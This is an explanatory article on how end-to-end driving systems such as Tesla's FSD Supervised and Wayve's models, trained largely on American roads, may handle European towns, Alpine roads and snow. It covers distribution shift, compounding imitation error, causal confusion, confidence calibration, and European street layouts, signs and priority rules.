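# Testing end-to-end driving systems from US roads in European towns, on Alpine roads and in snow

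## The systems and the roads they learned on

In an end-to-end driving system, one neural network, or a chain of networks trained together, turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The best-known example is Tesla's, which the company sells in North America as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised. Its European websites have used the name Tesla Assisted Driving since 8 October 2026. The functions are the same under both names, and the driver must watch the road and is responsible for the car. Tesla Mag's *Le FSD devient « Tesla Conduite Assistée » en Europe* (2026) counted eight European countries that allowed the system when the name changed.

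In April 2026, the Netherlands became the first European country to allow Tesla's system. *Article 39*, the evidence file behind Tesla's application for European approval, reported that owners had driven more than 6.5 billion miles with the system and listed no European country among those where they could use it. Driving in European towns, on Alpine roads and in heavy snow therefore raises the question of how far skill learned on one set of roads carries over to another, which is as much about training as about engineering.

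### From camera images to a planned path

The network receives images from the cameras around the car, the car's own speed and motion, and usually a route from the navigation system. It outputs a path for the next few seconds, which the steering, brakes and motor follow. Researchers use the term "policy" for the learned rule that turns these inputs into a path. The policy consists of a very large number of numerical parameters, whose values come from training rather than from a programmer.

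Training works mostly by imitation. Engineers record what the cameras show at each moment of a human's drive and the path the driver then takes. They feed the images to the network, compare its path with the human's, and adjust the parameters slightly to shrink the gap, repeating this for each clip. If *o* is the sensor input, *a* the human's path, *π* the policy and *d* the distance between two paths, training minimizes the average of *d*(*π*(*o*), *a*) over the recorded drives. This does not constrain what the policy does with an input unlike anything in those drives.

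Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, on the appeal of training everything at once. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs," he wrote. Gradients are the corrections that training applies to the parameters, so a steering error can change how the network processes images as well as how it steers. He gave examples of small judgements that are hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive around a puddle or to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Drivers in different countries may make these judgements differently.

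Imitation is still the main source of training signal, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). A policy that only copies human drives goes wrong when its small errors carry the car into positions that the human drivers never occupied. Researchers later added a command such as "turn left" or "go straight" as a further input (*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). This made the car steerable at junctions but did not teach the policy to recover from its mistakes.

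Some developers therefore refine the policy in simulation. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained policies in a simulator where the policy's own actions determine the next image. They produced the images either by reprojecting recorded footage or with a world model, a network that has learned to generate what the cameras would show next. They then tested the policies in simulation and in a real driver-assistance system. Such a simulator is still built from recorded drives, so it probably reflects the places where they were recorded.

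Many developers have used a different design. A perception module finds the lanes and other road users, a prediction module estimates where they will move, and a planning module chooses a path, often by following rules that programmers wrote. Cars of this type commonly carry lidar (laser ranging), radar and a high-definition map of the area. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes systems with thousands of rules that run into trouble when a car meets a scene none of them covers. But engineers can inspect what passes between the modules, and can edit a rule when the law changes at a border. A car that relies on a high-definition map can't drive in a town until someone has surveyed it, whereas a system that needs no such map can attempt any street.

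### Tesla's system and Wayve's

Tesla's car has eight cameras that give it a 360-degree view, along with motion sensors, satellite positioning and a cabin camera that monitors the driver. Tesla rejects high-definition maps and what it calls expensive sensors, though its network does use navigation maps as an input. Rivals such as Waymo add radar and lidar, and dpa-AFX's *Tesla benennt nach Kritik Assistenzsystem in Europa um* reports that critics consider cameras alone not safe enough in poor visibility or glaring sun.

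Wayve, a British company that Alex Kendall started in 2017, also trains end to end, but its model takes in radar and lidar data alongside images from seven or eight cameras. End-to-end training doesn't require a particular set of sensors. Wayve gathers much of its data from its own chauffeurs and safety drivers, and also collects data from the delivery vans of partners such as Ocado and DPD. It uses a model named GAIA to generate synthetic video of events too rare or dangerous to record. Wayve doesn't build cars, but Nissan is due to use its software for driver assistance from 2027. Its test cars in London have carried the safety drivers that the law requires. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) also mentions a robotaxi pilot that Wayve launched with Uber and Nissan in Tokyo in March 2026. Wayve is a useful comparison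 because it expanded in the opposite direction, from narrow London streets to San Francisco, Stuttgart and Japan.

### Supervision and its limits

FSD Supervised is a Level 2 system in the classification of SAE, an engineering society. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver supervises, responds to hazards the system doesn't handle, and takes over when necessary. The level describes how the maker has divided responsibility between car and driver, so a very capable system and a poor one can both be Level 2. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, stresses that a car with FSD Supervised is not self-driving. Dutch drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and keep their hands ready to take over.

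An intervention is when the human takes over or corrects the system, for instance by braking or turning the wheel. The number of interventions depends on who is in the driver's seat, so a lower count does not necessarily mean a better system. Tesla trains its European test operators to use the system with as little human input as possible. A nervous owner in the same car would intervene sooner. The number also depends on which events are counted. On its fixed test routes, Tesla counts only disengagements that fall within scenarios it defined in advance.

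A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designs it. Tesla defines this domain broadly. According to its US support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers can use the system on any type of roadway and engage it at any speed below 85 mph. Tesla warns in the user manual that low light, rain, snow, direct sun or fog can significantly degrade performance, but it leaves the driver to decide when conditions are too bad. A driver can therefore be allowed to use the system in a snowstorm that is well beyond what it handles reliably.

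### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, researchers give the network a recorded scene and score the path it plans. Common scores are the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the planned and recorded positions, and the final displacement error, which is the distance between them at the end of the path. The plan does not affect what comes next. If a policy drifts 20 centimetres too close to a parked van, the error counts towards the score, but the next recorded frame still shows the car where the human driver correctly kept it. In a closed-loop test, the next frame shows the car 20 centimetres closer to the van, and the policy has to plan from that position.

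Open-loop tests need little computing and repeat exactly, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats their scores only as auxiliary indicators. Closed-loop simulation captures these things, but it needs a lot of computing and the simulated world may not match the real one. A drive on a public road is closed-loop with nothing simulated, but a supervising driver who does the job properly ends many failures before anyone can see how they would have turned out.

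None of these tests shows by itself whether a place was new to the system. A test is zero-shot only if the system had no training data from that place, so confirming that it was zero-shot requires knowing what the system was trained on. The public knows rather little about Tesla's training data.

### "Trained mainly on US roads"

The phrase is common and plausible, but Tesla has not confirmed it with figures. electrive's *Tesla bringt Full Self Driving nach Europa* (2025) quotes a November 2025 release in which Tesla wrote that it trains the system on real video from billions of kilometres driven by a worldwide fleet of over six million cars. Tesla's web page *The Future of Transport* gives the amount as over 100 years of anonymous driving scenarios. Neither statement breaks the data down by country.

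Fleet mileage is a poor substitute for such a split, because Tesla discards nearly all the data its fleet produces. Elluswamy has said that the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day. If the two figures count time in the same way, the 100 years of training material equal about five hours of the fleet's output. Teslarati reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also estimated that one mile in 10,000 is useful for training. How Tesla selects the data matters more than the mileage, but the company does not publish its method.

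By Tesla's own count, people manually drove its cars with active safety features about 25.0 billion miles in North America and 7.8 billion in Europe from January to October 2025. European owners therefore drove just under a quarter of the combined total, before any of them could use FSD Supervised. It is unknown how much of their footage Tesla used for training.

One European source is public. Tesla has had trained operators drive by hand in Europe to collect what it terms "Golden Manual" data, for training and validating the end-to-end model. It lists that mileage separately from its European test driving with the system switched on:

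| Country | Golden Manual driving (miles) | Driving with FSD Supervised (miles) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Germany | 201,507 | 193,805 |
| United Kingdom | 182,600 | 50,001 |
| France | 159,764 | 89,444 |
| Netherlands | 95,019 | 157,723 |
| Spain | 90,489 | 166,936 |
| Italy | 83,898 | 69,586 |
| Switzerland | 57,735 | 44,329 |
| Finland | 37,772 | 40,064 |
| All European countries | 1,953,566 | 993,940 |

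The eight named countries make up less than half of the Golden Manual total, and Tesla does not break down the rest. It also does not say how many of the Swiss miles were driven over mountain passes or how many of the Finnish miles were driven on snow.

If Musk's ratio of one in ten thousand is roughly right, the 25 billion miles shrink to 2.5 million, which is close to the two million. The comparison is crude, because Tesla surely does not use every Golden Manual mile either. Still, it makes "trained mainly on US roads" an unsafe premise for an argument about what the system has never encountered.

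Footage from a test drive may also help to train a later version of the system. Tesla states in a privacy notice for its validation vehicles that it collects sensor data to develop, train and validate its algorithms. It says that it did not train the system on the specific routes it used for tests in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. That is a meaningful safeguard against memorised streets, but it does not make Munich zero-shot, given 200,000 miles of Golden Manual driving in Germany.

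### The European versions

The software differs as well. RDW states that the US version is "NOT comparable" to the European one. Nedelea reports in *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* that passengers on Tesla's European ride-alongs, with Tesla staff driving, found a maximum-speed setting and an offset in place of the American speed profiles. Tesla has not disclosed in any of these documents whether the underlying network also differs, or by how much.

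Version numbers alone do not show whether cars in Europe and North America run the same driving system, because Tesla numbers the driving system and the whole car's software separately. The build usually associated with the ride-alongs of 2025–26, 14.1.7, is numbered in the driving system's series, while the Dutch approval names car software version 2026.3.6. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports that driving system 14.3 reached American cars inside car software 2026.2.9.6. The same car software can also carry different driving systems in different regions. According to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla update 2026.2.9 in Europe shows FSD v14-like blue underglow*, release 2026.2.9 carried driving system 14.2.2.5 in North America and no FSD in Europe.

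By the time of the Dutch approval, Tesla had driven more than 1.6 million kilometres in Europe with the system active. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the system had about 70,000 European users, who drove about a million kilometres a day with it. If Tesla trains on any of the footage from these drives, less of Europe will be new to each later version.

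A smooth drive through an Italian hill town therefore has several possible explanations, and distinguishing them takes more evidence. The system may be able to handle streets unlike any in its training data. The training data may have included many similar streets, perhaps nearby. Or someone may have filmed several drives and published only the good ones.

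## Why a learned driver can fail on unfamiliar roads

A policy trained on US roads may drive badly in an Italian hill town because the streets look unlike anything in its training data, because the local rules differ, or because it relies on something that only American roads provide. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. A shift doesn't make failure certain, but it weakens the main reason to expect success, which is that the policy did well on similar drives.

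### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let *x* be a scene as the car's sensors record it and *y* the right action in that scene. The distribution *p*(*x*) describes how often each scene occurs, and *p*(*y*|*x*) describes which action is right for a given scene. Training fits the policy to pairs of scene and action from recorded drives, so the policy depends on both distributions. Either can change when the car moves to a new region.

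In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y*|*x*) does not. Suppose a delivery van blocks half of a lane between two stone walls. In both Ohio and Umbria, a good driver slows down, checks for oncoming traffic and passes if there is room. But the scene is much rarer in Ohio, so a policy trained on Ohio driving has few examples of it to imitate.

In concept shift, *p*(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same scene calls for a different action. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2023) gives the example of a policy that learned to turn at junctions in San Francisco. It may work fairly well in Washington, more than 2,400 miles away, but fail in New York City. New York bans right turns on red, although the red light looks the same in all three cities. Local customs also differ. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green, so an oncoming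 car that accelerates promptly has to brake.

Adding New York footage to the training set does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose that in 80% of the clips showing a red light and a clear road, the human turns right, and in the other 20% the human waits because the law requires it. If training minimizes the squared distance to the human's path, the policy learns the weighted average of the two, and the car creeps into the junction, which is wrong in both cities. Zhu and colleagues therefore gave their policy the region as an extra input. It outperformed comparison policies by over 14% on recorded scenes and by 30% in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They also changed the training objective, so the region input does not account for the whole gain.

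Once the input *x* includes the region, New York's ban on turning at a red light no longer changes *p*(*y*|*x*), because "red light in New York" and "red light in San Francisco" are different inputs. The policy still needs examples from New York, or some other source for the rule. More footage from California can make the policy better at driving on narrow streets, but the policy can't learn from it that another city bans a turn.

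### How the mix of roads changes a failure rate

A policy's overall failure rate can rise in a new region even if the policy performs exactly as well as before on every type of road. Let *w*ₖ be the share of driving on road type *k* and *r*ₖ the number of interventions per 1,000 km on that type. The overall rate is

*r* = Σₖ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

The figures in this example are invented:

| Road type | Interventions per 1,000 km | Share at home | Contribution at home | Share in new region | Contribution in new region |
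|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Motorways | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 35% | 0.35 |
| Wide suburban roads | 4 | 48% | 1.92 | 35% | 1.40 |
| Dense town streets | 40 | 2% | 0.80 | 28% | 11.20 |
| Snowy mountain roads | 100 | 0% | 0.00 | 2% | 2.00 |
| All roads | | 100% | 3.2 | 100% | 15.0 |

The rate rises from 3.2 to 15.0 even though the policy is the same, and town streets account for most of the increase. If engineers halved the rate on every type of road before the move, the rate in the new region would still be 7.5, more than twice the original 3.2 at home. Comparing overall rates would then make the improved policy look worse than the original. This matters when comparing Tesla's figures between regions.

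The home figure also doesn't reflect the true rate on snowy mountain roads, because their share at home is zero. If that rate were 1,000 instead of 100, the home figure would still be 3.2, but the figure in the new region would be about 33.

The example assumes that town streets in the new region are no harder than those at home. If the new streets are narrower or the signs unfamiliar, the 40 rises too, and the two effects multiply. Training can add to the problem if town streets make up only 2% of the clips, because they then have little weight in the average error that training minimizes. The policy therefore fits motorways and suburbs best. Developers can counter this by selecting clips of rare scenes.

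### Compounding error

If a small error puts the car in a position the human drivers were never in, the policy's next action is also more likely to be wrong, so mistakes can accumulate.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can matter. Let *T* be the number of steps in a drive and *ε* the probability that the policy picks a different action from the human in a situation that the human encountered. Each step costs between 0 and 1. If *J*(*π*) is the policy's expected total cost and *J*(*π*\*) the human's, then

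*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*

If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the added cost would be at most *Tε*. A one-minute drive at ten steps per second has 600 steps. With *ε* = 0.00001, *Tε* is 0.006 and *T*²*ε* is 3.6, which is 600 times as large.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) briefly explains why the bound grows with the square of the number of steps. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1). If the policy never recovers, it incurs the full cost at each of the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. In the one-minute drive, the chance of any mistake is about 0.6%, and on average half the drive, or 300 steps, remains when it happens. The expected cost is therefore about 1.8, half the bound. If the policy recovered at once, mistakes would begin equally often, but each would add the cost of only one step, and the total would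 be 0.006.

The bound describes the worst case. Some artificial problems reach it, but a real car with visible lane markings often returns to the middle of the lane, and human drivers make small corrections that the policy can copy. The bound also assumes that the policy drives on the same kind of roads as the human did, so errors can compound even on familiar roads. On unfamiliar roads, *ε* itself is likely to be higher. At *ε* = 0.001, the bound for the same minute is 360 out of a possible 600.

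Training data that includes recoveries weakens the effect. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger. The policy drives, a human states the right action for each situation the policy got into, and engineers add these pairs to the data and retrain. After several rounds the data cover the policy's own mistakes. If *ε* is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, the bound becomes

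*J*(*π*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *uTε*

where *u* is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the human drives from then on. When the human can correct a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the added cost grows only with *T*. When nobody can correct it, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. A drift of 20 centimetres is easy to correct on a wide suburban road, but between stone walls it may already have caused a collision.

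Owners' interventions provide some such data, but only from moments when a driver chose to take over. Closed-loop training in a simulator, as in Goff and colleagues' work, provides far more. Both help most on roads similar to those where the corrections took place.

Later theory is divided on how serious the problem is without such data. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain imitation can achieve linear growth in *T*. The result requires training with log-loss, a human who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a network that can represent the human's behaviour exactly. It also relies on learning to match the human's action exactly with high probability, which makes sense for a choice between "left" and "right" but not for a steering angle.

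*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a more pessimistic result for continuous actions such as steering. In some control problems, the error of any simple imitator grows exponentially in *T*, even when the system would settle down if left alone. A simple imitator here is one whose action varies smoothly with the situation and contains no elaborate randomness. Plain imitation does work if the human's drives are varied enough to cover the situations around the ideal path. In the paper's simulations, policies that generate actions with a diffusion model (a network that turns random noise into an output step by step) accumulated less error, and policies that carried out four or eight planned actions at a time did better still. Driving systems also plan several seconds ahead, but one that replans many times a second carries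 out only the start of each plan, so it probably gains less from this.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also copy the right actions for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn when to brake. The first receives images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded drives well, but only the second drives well when it controls the car. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after someone has braked.

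Testing on recorded drives does not expose the fault, because the light and the braking go together there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical policy did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out drives better, scoring 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove worse, averaging 2.94 interventions against 1.30 and 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision averages have wide margins of error, but the policy with the history did worse on every driving measure. The likely reason is that past motion predicts a human's next action very well without causing it.

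Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar fault in driving policies tested in the CARLA simulator. In recorded drives, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next, so their policies learned to keep a stationary car stationary. Some stopped and never set off again. Training the network to predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it. The failure rates are out of date because they come from old, small networks in a simulator, but the mechanism does not depend on the size of the network.

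Moving to another country can expose a false cue of this kind. In the United States, a yellow line separates opposing traffic and white lines separate lanes in the same direction. In Italy, both are normally white. A policy that identified the oncoming lane by the colour of the line would pass every American test but could fail on an Italian country road. Nobody has shown that Tesla's network depends on line colour, but a good record in America would not rule it out.

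*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) states that if a false cue accompanies the right action everywhere in the training data, statistics from those data cannot separate it from the true cause. A few hours of Italian footage might help with the yellow line where another billion American miles would not, because line colour does not indicate the direction of traffic in Italy. Local data can therefore be much more useful than their share of the total suggests.

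Engineers can also break the link deliberately. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could ignore different parts of its input. To find out which parts mattered, they then let it drive or asked an expert about selected situations. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists other remedies, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and letting the policy learn by trial and error in 3D reconstructions of real scenes. During trial and error, the policy gets a poor reward when a false cue misleads it. But the reconstruction must contain such a case, and a simulator built only from American roads would have yellow centre lines throughout.

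### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Supervision would be easier if the system's confidence dropped whenever it was about to be wrong. There is no guarantee that it does. Some policies output a single path and no measure of confidence at all. Others score several candidate paths and convert the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ)

where *s*ᵢ is the score of path *i*. If three paths have scores of 8, 2 and 1, the first receives a probability of 99.7%. The probabilities must add up to one, so they only compare the candidates with each other. A high value does not mean that the best candidate is good, or that the network has ever processed a similar scene.

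Training pushes the scores towards sensible values on the recorded scenes but does not constrain them elsewhere. Causal confusion makes this worse, because the confidence then depends on the false cue, which can be familiar even when the scene is new. To the policy that relies on line colour, an Italian two-lane road with a white centre line looks like an American road with two lanes in the same direction. Moving into the left lane to overtake is often right on the American road, so the policy could also give that path a high probability in Italy, where the left lane carries oncoming traffic.

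A network's confidence falls in many unfamiliar scenes, and developers can improve this signal. For example, they can train several networks from different random starting values and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Codevilla and colleagues found that two networks differing only in these values failed in different ways, one by colliding more often and the other by stopping too often, so disagreement between them would have been informative. But networks trained on the same drives can also learn the same false cue and agree on the wrong path.

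There is little direct evidence about how confident current driving systems are abroad. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result: three of six policies planned to drive faster when images were edited to look like night. This shows a lack of caution rather than misplaced confidence, and the study tested the policies only on recorded scenes.

### The case for large and varied training data

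The counterargument is that few scenes are new in every respect. A narrow street in Siena combines walls, parked cars, pedestrians and poor visibility, and a large fleet has recorded all of these somewhere. If a scene has six features, such as road width, surface and lighting, and each has ten variants, there are a million possible combinations. A policy that handles each feature separately could cope with all of them after learning only the sixty variants.

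The argument is weakest in assuming that a policy can handle together what it learned separately. A narrow street, a row of parked cars and an oncoming bus are each manageable, but together they may require the car to reverse, which none of them requires alone. The argument also doesn't address concept shift, since no combination of American scenes contains an Italian traffic rule. It is still a serious argument about covariate shift, and it explains how a policy could drive well on streets it has never encountered.

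Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, offer some evidence that a policy's performance on unfamiliar roads can depend on the roads it trained on. They trained policies on 5,000 scenes from either Waymo's motion dataset or the Boston part of the NuPlan dataset, then tested each policy on the other set. The Waymo scenes had more vehicles on average (85 against 52), longer routes and more junctions. Of ten policies that moved from Waymo's scenes to NuPlan, eight left the road less often than their counterparts trained on NuPlan. In the other direction, nine of ten left the road more often than their counterparts trained on Waymo.

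The advantage was less clear on other measures. Only three of the ten policies trained on Waymo's scenes reached their destination more often than the NuPlan-trained ones. Both datasets record American roads. The policies also learned by trial and error from lidar-like distance readings, so the experiment did not test whether a camera-based network can handle unfamiliar surfaces, signs or weather.

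Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions, especially in a new town or new weather. All the hours came from one town with 2.9 km of road, so the additional 90 hours mostly repeated the same streets. The result is therefore evidence against volume without variety, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to doubt that more data helps. Advocates of large fleets can accept this evidence. The disagreement is over how much variety is enough and whether a particular system's training data contain it.

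An experiment could settle much of this. Developers would train several versions of a policy on the same number of hours of driving, with the number of cities ranging from five to hundreds. They would test every version in towns missing from all the training sets, so that memorised streets could not help, and report failures separately for each type of road, so that the mix of roads did not distort the comparison. If the gap between familiar and new towns shrank towards zero as the number of cities grew, new towns would be mostly combinations of familiar parts. If the gap persisted and a small amount of local footage then closed it, the original data lacked something that recombining familiar parts could not supply. The types of failure would help to identify what was missing. For example, illegal turns would suggest that the policy had not learned a rule, while scraped mirrors would suggest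 too little practice in narrow streets. Tesla has the data and the computers to run this experiment, but outsiders can test only the versions it releases.

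## European towns: street layout, road users, signs and rules

For a driving policy trained mainly on American roads, the street layout of a European town is a covariate shift, because the inputs differ from those in training. The traffic law is a concept shift, because the correct action in the same situation can differ.

### Two cars in a street with room for one

Suppose a street is 4.6 metres wide between the house fronts, and a 40-metre row of parked cars takes up 2.1 metres of that width, leaving a gap of 2.5 metres. A car that measures 2.1 metres across its mirrors fits through with 20 centimetres to spare on each side, but it has no room in the gap to pass an oncoming car that appears at the far end.

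The system has to estimate the gap before it enters. A camera measures angles, so the width *W* follows roughly from the angle *θ* between the wall and the parked cars and the distance *D* to them:

*W* ≈ *Dθ*

A 5% error in the distance produces a 5% error in the width, or about 12 centimetres. The estimated clearance on each side could then be from 14 to 26 centimetres. In a 12-foot (3.66-metre) lane, the standard width on American interstate highways, the same percentage error is 18 centimetres, but the car has 78 centimetres on each side, so the error hardly matters. The estimate improves as the car gets closer, but by then the car may already be blocking the street.

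When two cars meet beside a row of parked cars that leaves room for only one, one of the drivers has to wait. Suppose both cars travel at 18 km/h and each needs eight seconds to pass the row. The system's car would reach the row in two seconds and the oncoming car in six. If the system's car goes first, the oncoming driver waits four seconds. If the oncoming car goes first, the system's car waits twelve. In many countries the driver with the obstruction on their own side should give way, even if that makes the wait longer, and some narrow streets have signs that give one direction priority. Drivers also use informal signals, whose meaning can vary by country. A flash of the headlights usually offers the other driver the way in Britain, but in Italy it often warns that the driver flashing is coming through.

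The two drivers also influence each other. If the system's car slows early, the oncoming driver will probably go. If it slows late and then hesitates, both may stop, start and stop again. Only a closed-loop test can measure how well a policy handles this interaction.

If both cars have entered, one must reverse or use the edge of the pavement. To reverse, the system needs to plan a path back past the obstacles it has just passed, to a space it may no longer be able to see. Drivers on wide roads rarely do this, so recordings of their driving contain few examples. They also nearly always stay off the kerb, and a policy that imitates them will too. In an old town with a low kerb, putting two wheels on the pavement may be the only way to let a bus through. Whether that is legal depends on the country, and it is safe only when nobody is walking there. Narrow mountain roads may have a drop beside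 them instead of a pavement.

### Parked cars, hidden junctions and roundabouts

One awkward layout can cause the same failure repeatedly. The University of Queensland (2026) published an account of 100 days with Tesla's system in Australia. The car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a certain small bridge, which most drivers would cross without thinking.

Most US states require drivers to park facing the direction of traffic, so parked cars indicate which way a lane runs. In Britain, drivers may park facing either way during the day, so a policy that had learned to use this cue could misjudge a lane's direction, much as one that relied on yellow centre lines could misjudge an Italian road. The policy should also pass parked cars but stay behind cars waiting in a queue, so it has to tell them apart. This can be hard where drivers stop half on the pavement and stay in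 the car, because a brake light may be the only visible difference.

At junctions in old towns, the buildings often stand at the corner. The driver's eyes and the car's side cameras are roughly two metres behind the front bumper, so the front of the car enters the crossing street before either has a clear view along it. A careful driver therefore creeps forward. Approach speed also matters, because with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 26 metres from 50 km/h.

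American drivers encounter roundabouts less often than Europeans do. A small one may be just a painted circle that lorries drive over, so the policy has to recognise from the paint and the signs that circulating traffic has priority. On a large roundabout with several lanes, the driver must choose the lane for their exit before entering. Zhu and colleagues trained their policy to plan 2.5 seconds ahead, which is 21 metres at 30 km/h. Such a plan ends before the exit of a large roundabout, so the policy has to choose its lane from the route and the signs. In Dutch towns, cyclists on a roundabout's ring path normally have priority over cars leaving the roundabout, but outside towns they normally don't.

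### Trams, cyclists and shared space

A tram can't swerve and needs a long distance to stop. Its rails run along the road like lane markings, but they may curve out of the lane and across a car's path. At some stops, passengers step directly into the traffic lane, and in several countries drivers must stop for them. San Francisco and a few other American cities also have street trams, so a large American dataset probably contains some of these scenes.

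European towns can have far more cyclists than American ones. In Copenhagen, 49% of trips to work and education were by bicycle, according to the city's bicycle account for 2018. In Portland, Oregon, which has one of the highest cycling shares of any large American city, the US Census Bureau estimated that about 6% of commuters cycled in 2017. The figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but the gap is far too big for that to explain it.

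More cyclists can make a manoeuvre disproportionately harder. Suppose a driver wants to turn right across a cycle path and needs a gap of *g* seconds. If cyclists arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second, the average wait is

(e^(*qg*) − 1 − *qg*) / *q*

A driver who needs a four-second gap between cyclists waits 0.4 seconds on average when one cyclist passes every 20 seconds, about nine seconds when one passes every two seconds, and about 50 seconds when one passes every second. A policy trained on roads with few cyclists can wait there for a comfortable gap and lose almost no time. In Copenhagen the same behaviour would hold up the traffic behind it for most of a green light. Human drivers there edge forward and watch whether the cyclists slow down, which is much harder to do safely than waiting for a gap.

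Cyclists also ride where an American driver would not expect them. Brussels and other cities let them ride both ways along many streets that are one-way for cars, so a driver can meet oncoming bicycles even where an arrow rules out oncoming cars.

In shared space, planners remove kerbs and lane markings so that everyone shares the same surface. In a Belgian home zone, or *woonerf*, people may walk and children may play across the full width of the street, and cars must keep to 20 km/h. A driving policy that depends on lane edges has little information to use in such streets, so it has to plan mostly from how people move.

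### Signs and priority

Most European countries follow the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals of 1968. American signs follow the federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, or MUTCD. Stop signs are red octagons under both systems and give-way signs are triangles that point down, so some of what a network learns in America should carry over. The main differences, together with two from traffic law, are these:

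| Situation | United States | Most of continental Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | White rectangle with the words "SPEED LIMIT" and a number in mph | Red ring around a number in km/h |
| Hazard warning | Yellow diamond | Triangle with a red border |
| Road with priority | No equivalent sign | Yellow diamond with a white border |
| Two cars at an unsigned junction | The driver on the left gives way if both arrive at about the same time | The driver gives way to traffic from the right, even if it arrives later |
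| Right turn at a red light | Legal in most places unless a sign forbids it | Illegal unless a sign or arrow permits it |

New sign shapes are probably the easiest part to learn, because their number is limited and they barely vary. A sign that resembles a different American one is more likely to mislead the system. The European priority diamond, for example, looks rather like a blank American warning sign, but it means that traffic from the side streets must wait.

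Priority to the right is harder because it often depends on the lack of a sign. Side streets off a wide American street usually have stop signs, so a driver can carry on, but on a similar street in Belgium or France the driver may have to brake for a car coming out of a small lane on the right. The system must establish whether it has passed a priority diamond that still applies and whether the side street has a stop or give-way sign. It would see only the back of that sign, and a tree could hide it altogether. Giving way every time is unsafe, because a car that brakes for no reason on a priority road may be hit from behind.

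A network that receives the country as an input can learn both this rule and the ban on turning at a red light. Zhu and colleagues combined recordings from 11 locations and gave their network either a city label or the label of an automatically grouped neighbourhood. They found that parts of the trained network distinguished left-hand from right-hand traffic, although nobody had programmed this. A network needs more local information to follow speed limits, because these change from one street to the next.

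### When the sign is out of view

Many European speed limits apply to a whole area. A "zone 30" sign sets a limit of 30 km/h on every street beyond it until the driver passes a sign that ends the zone. In many countries, a sign with the name of a town sets a limit of 50 km/h without showing a number.

Two streets can look identical to the cameras but have different speed limits. For example, the limit is 30 km/h if the car passed a zone 30 sign 600 metres ago, but 50 km/h if it passed only the town sign. A policy that uses only the current image must choose the same speed on both streets. If half the training clips come from each street and the human drivers kept to the limit, training on squared error pushes the policy to the average, 40 km/h, as in the example of the red lights. The car is then 10 km/h too fast in the 30 zone and 10 km/h too slow on the other street. More footage of the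 same two streets would not help, because the current image doesn't show which sign the car passed.

A driving system can remember the speed limit from the zone sign. After 72 seconds at 30 km/h, the car is 600 m past the sign, and a network that retains only the last few seconds of video no longer has the sign in memory. The system can simply save the limit separately when it passes the sign and keep it until the end of the zone. But it must also save the type of sign, because in Belgium an ordinary 30 km/h sign applies only as far as the next junction, whereas a zone sign continues to apply after it. A system that mistook a zone sign for an ordinary one would drop the limit too early.

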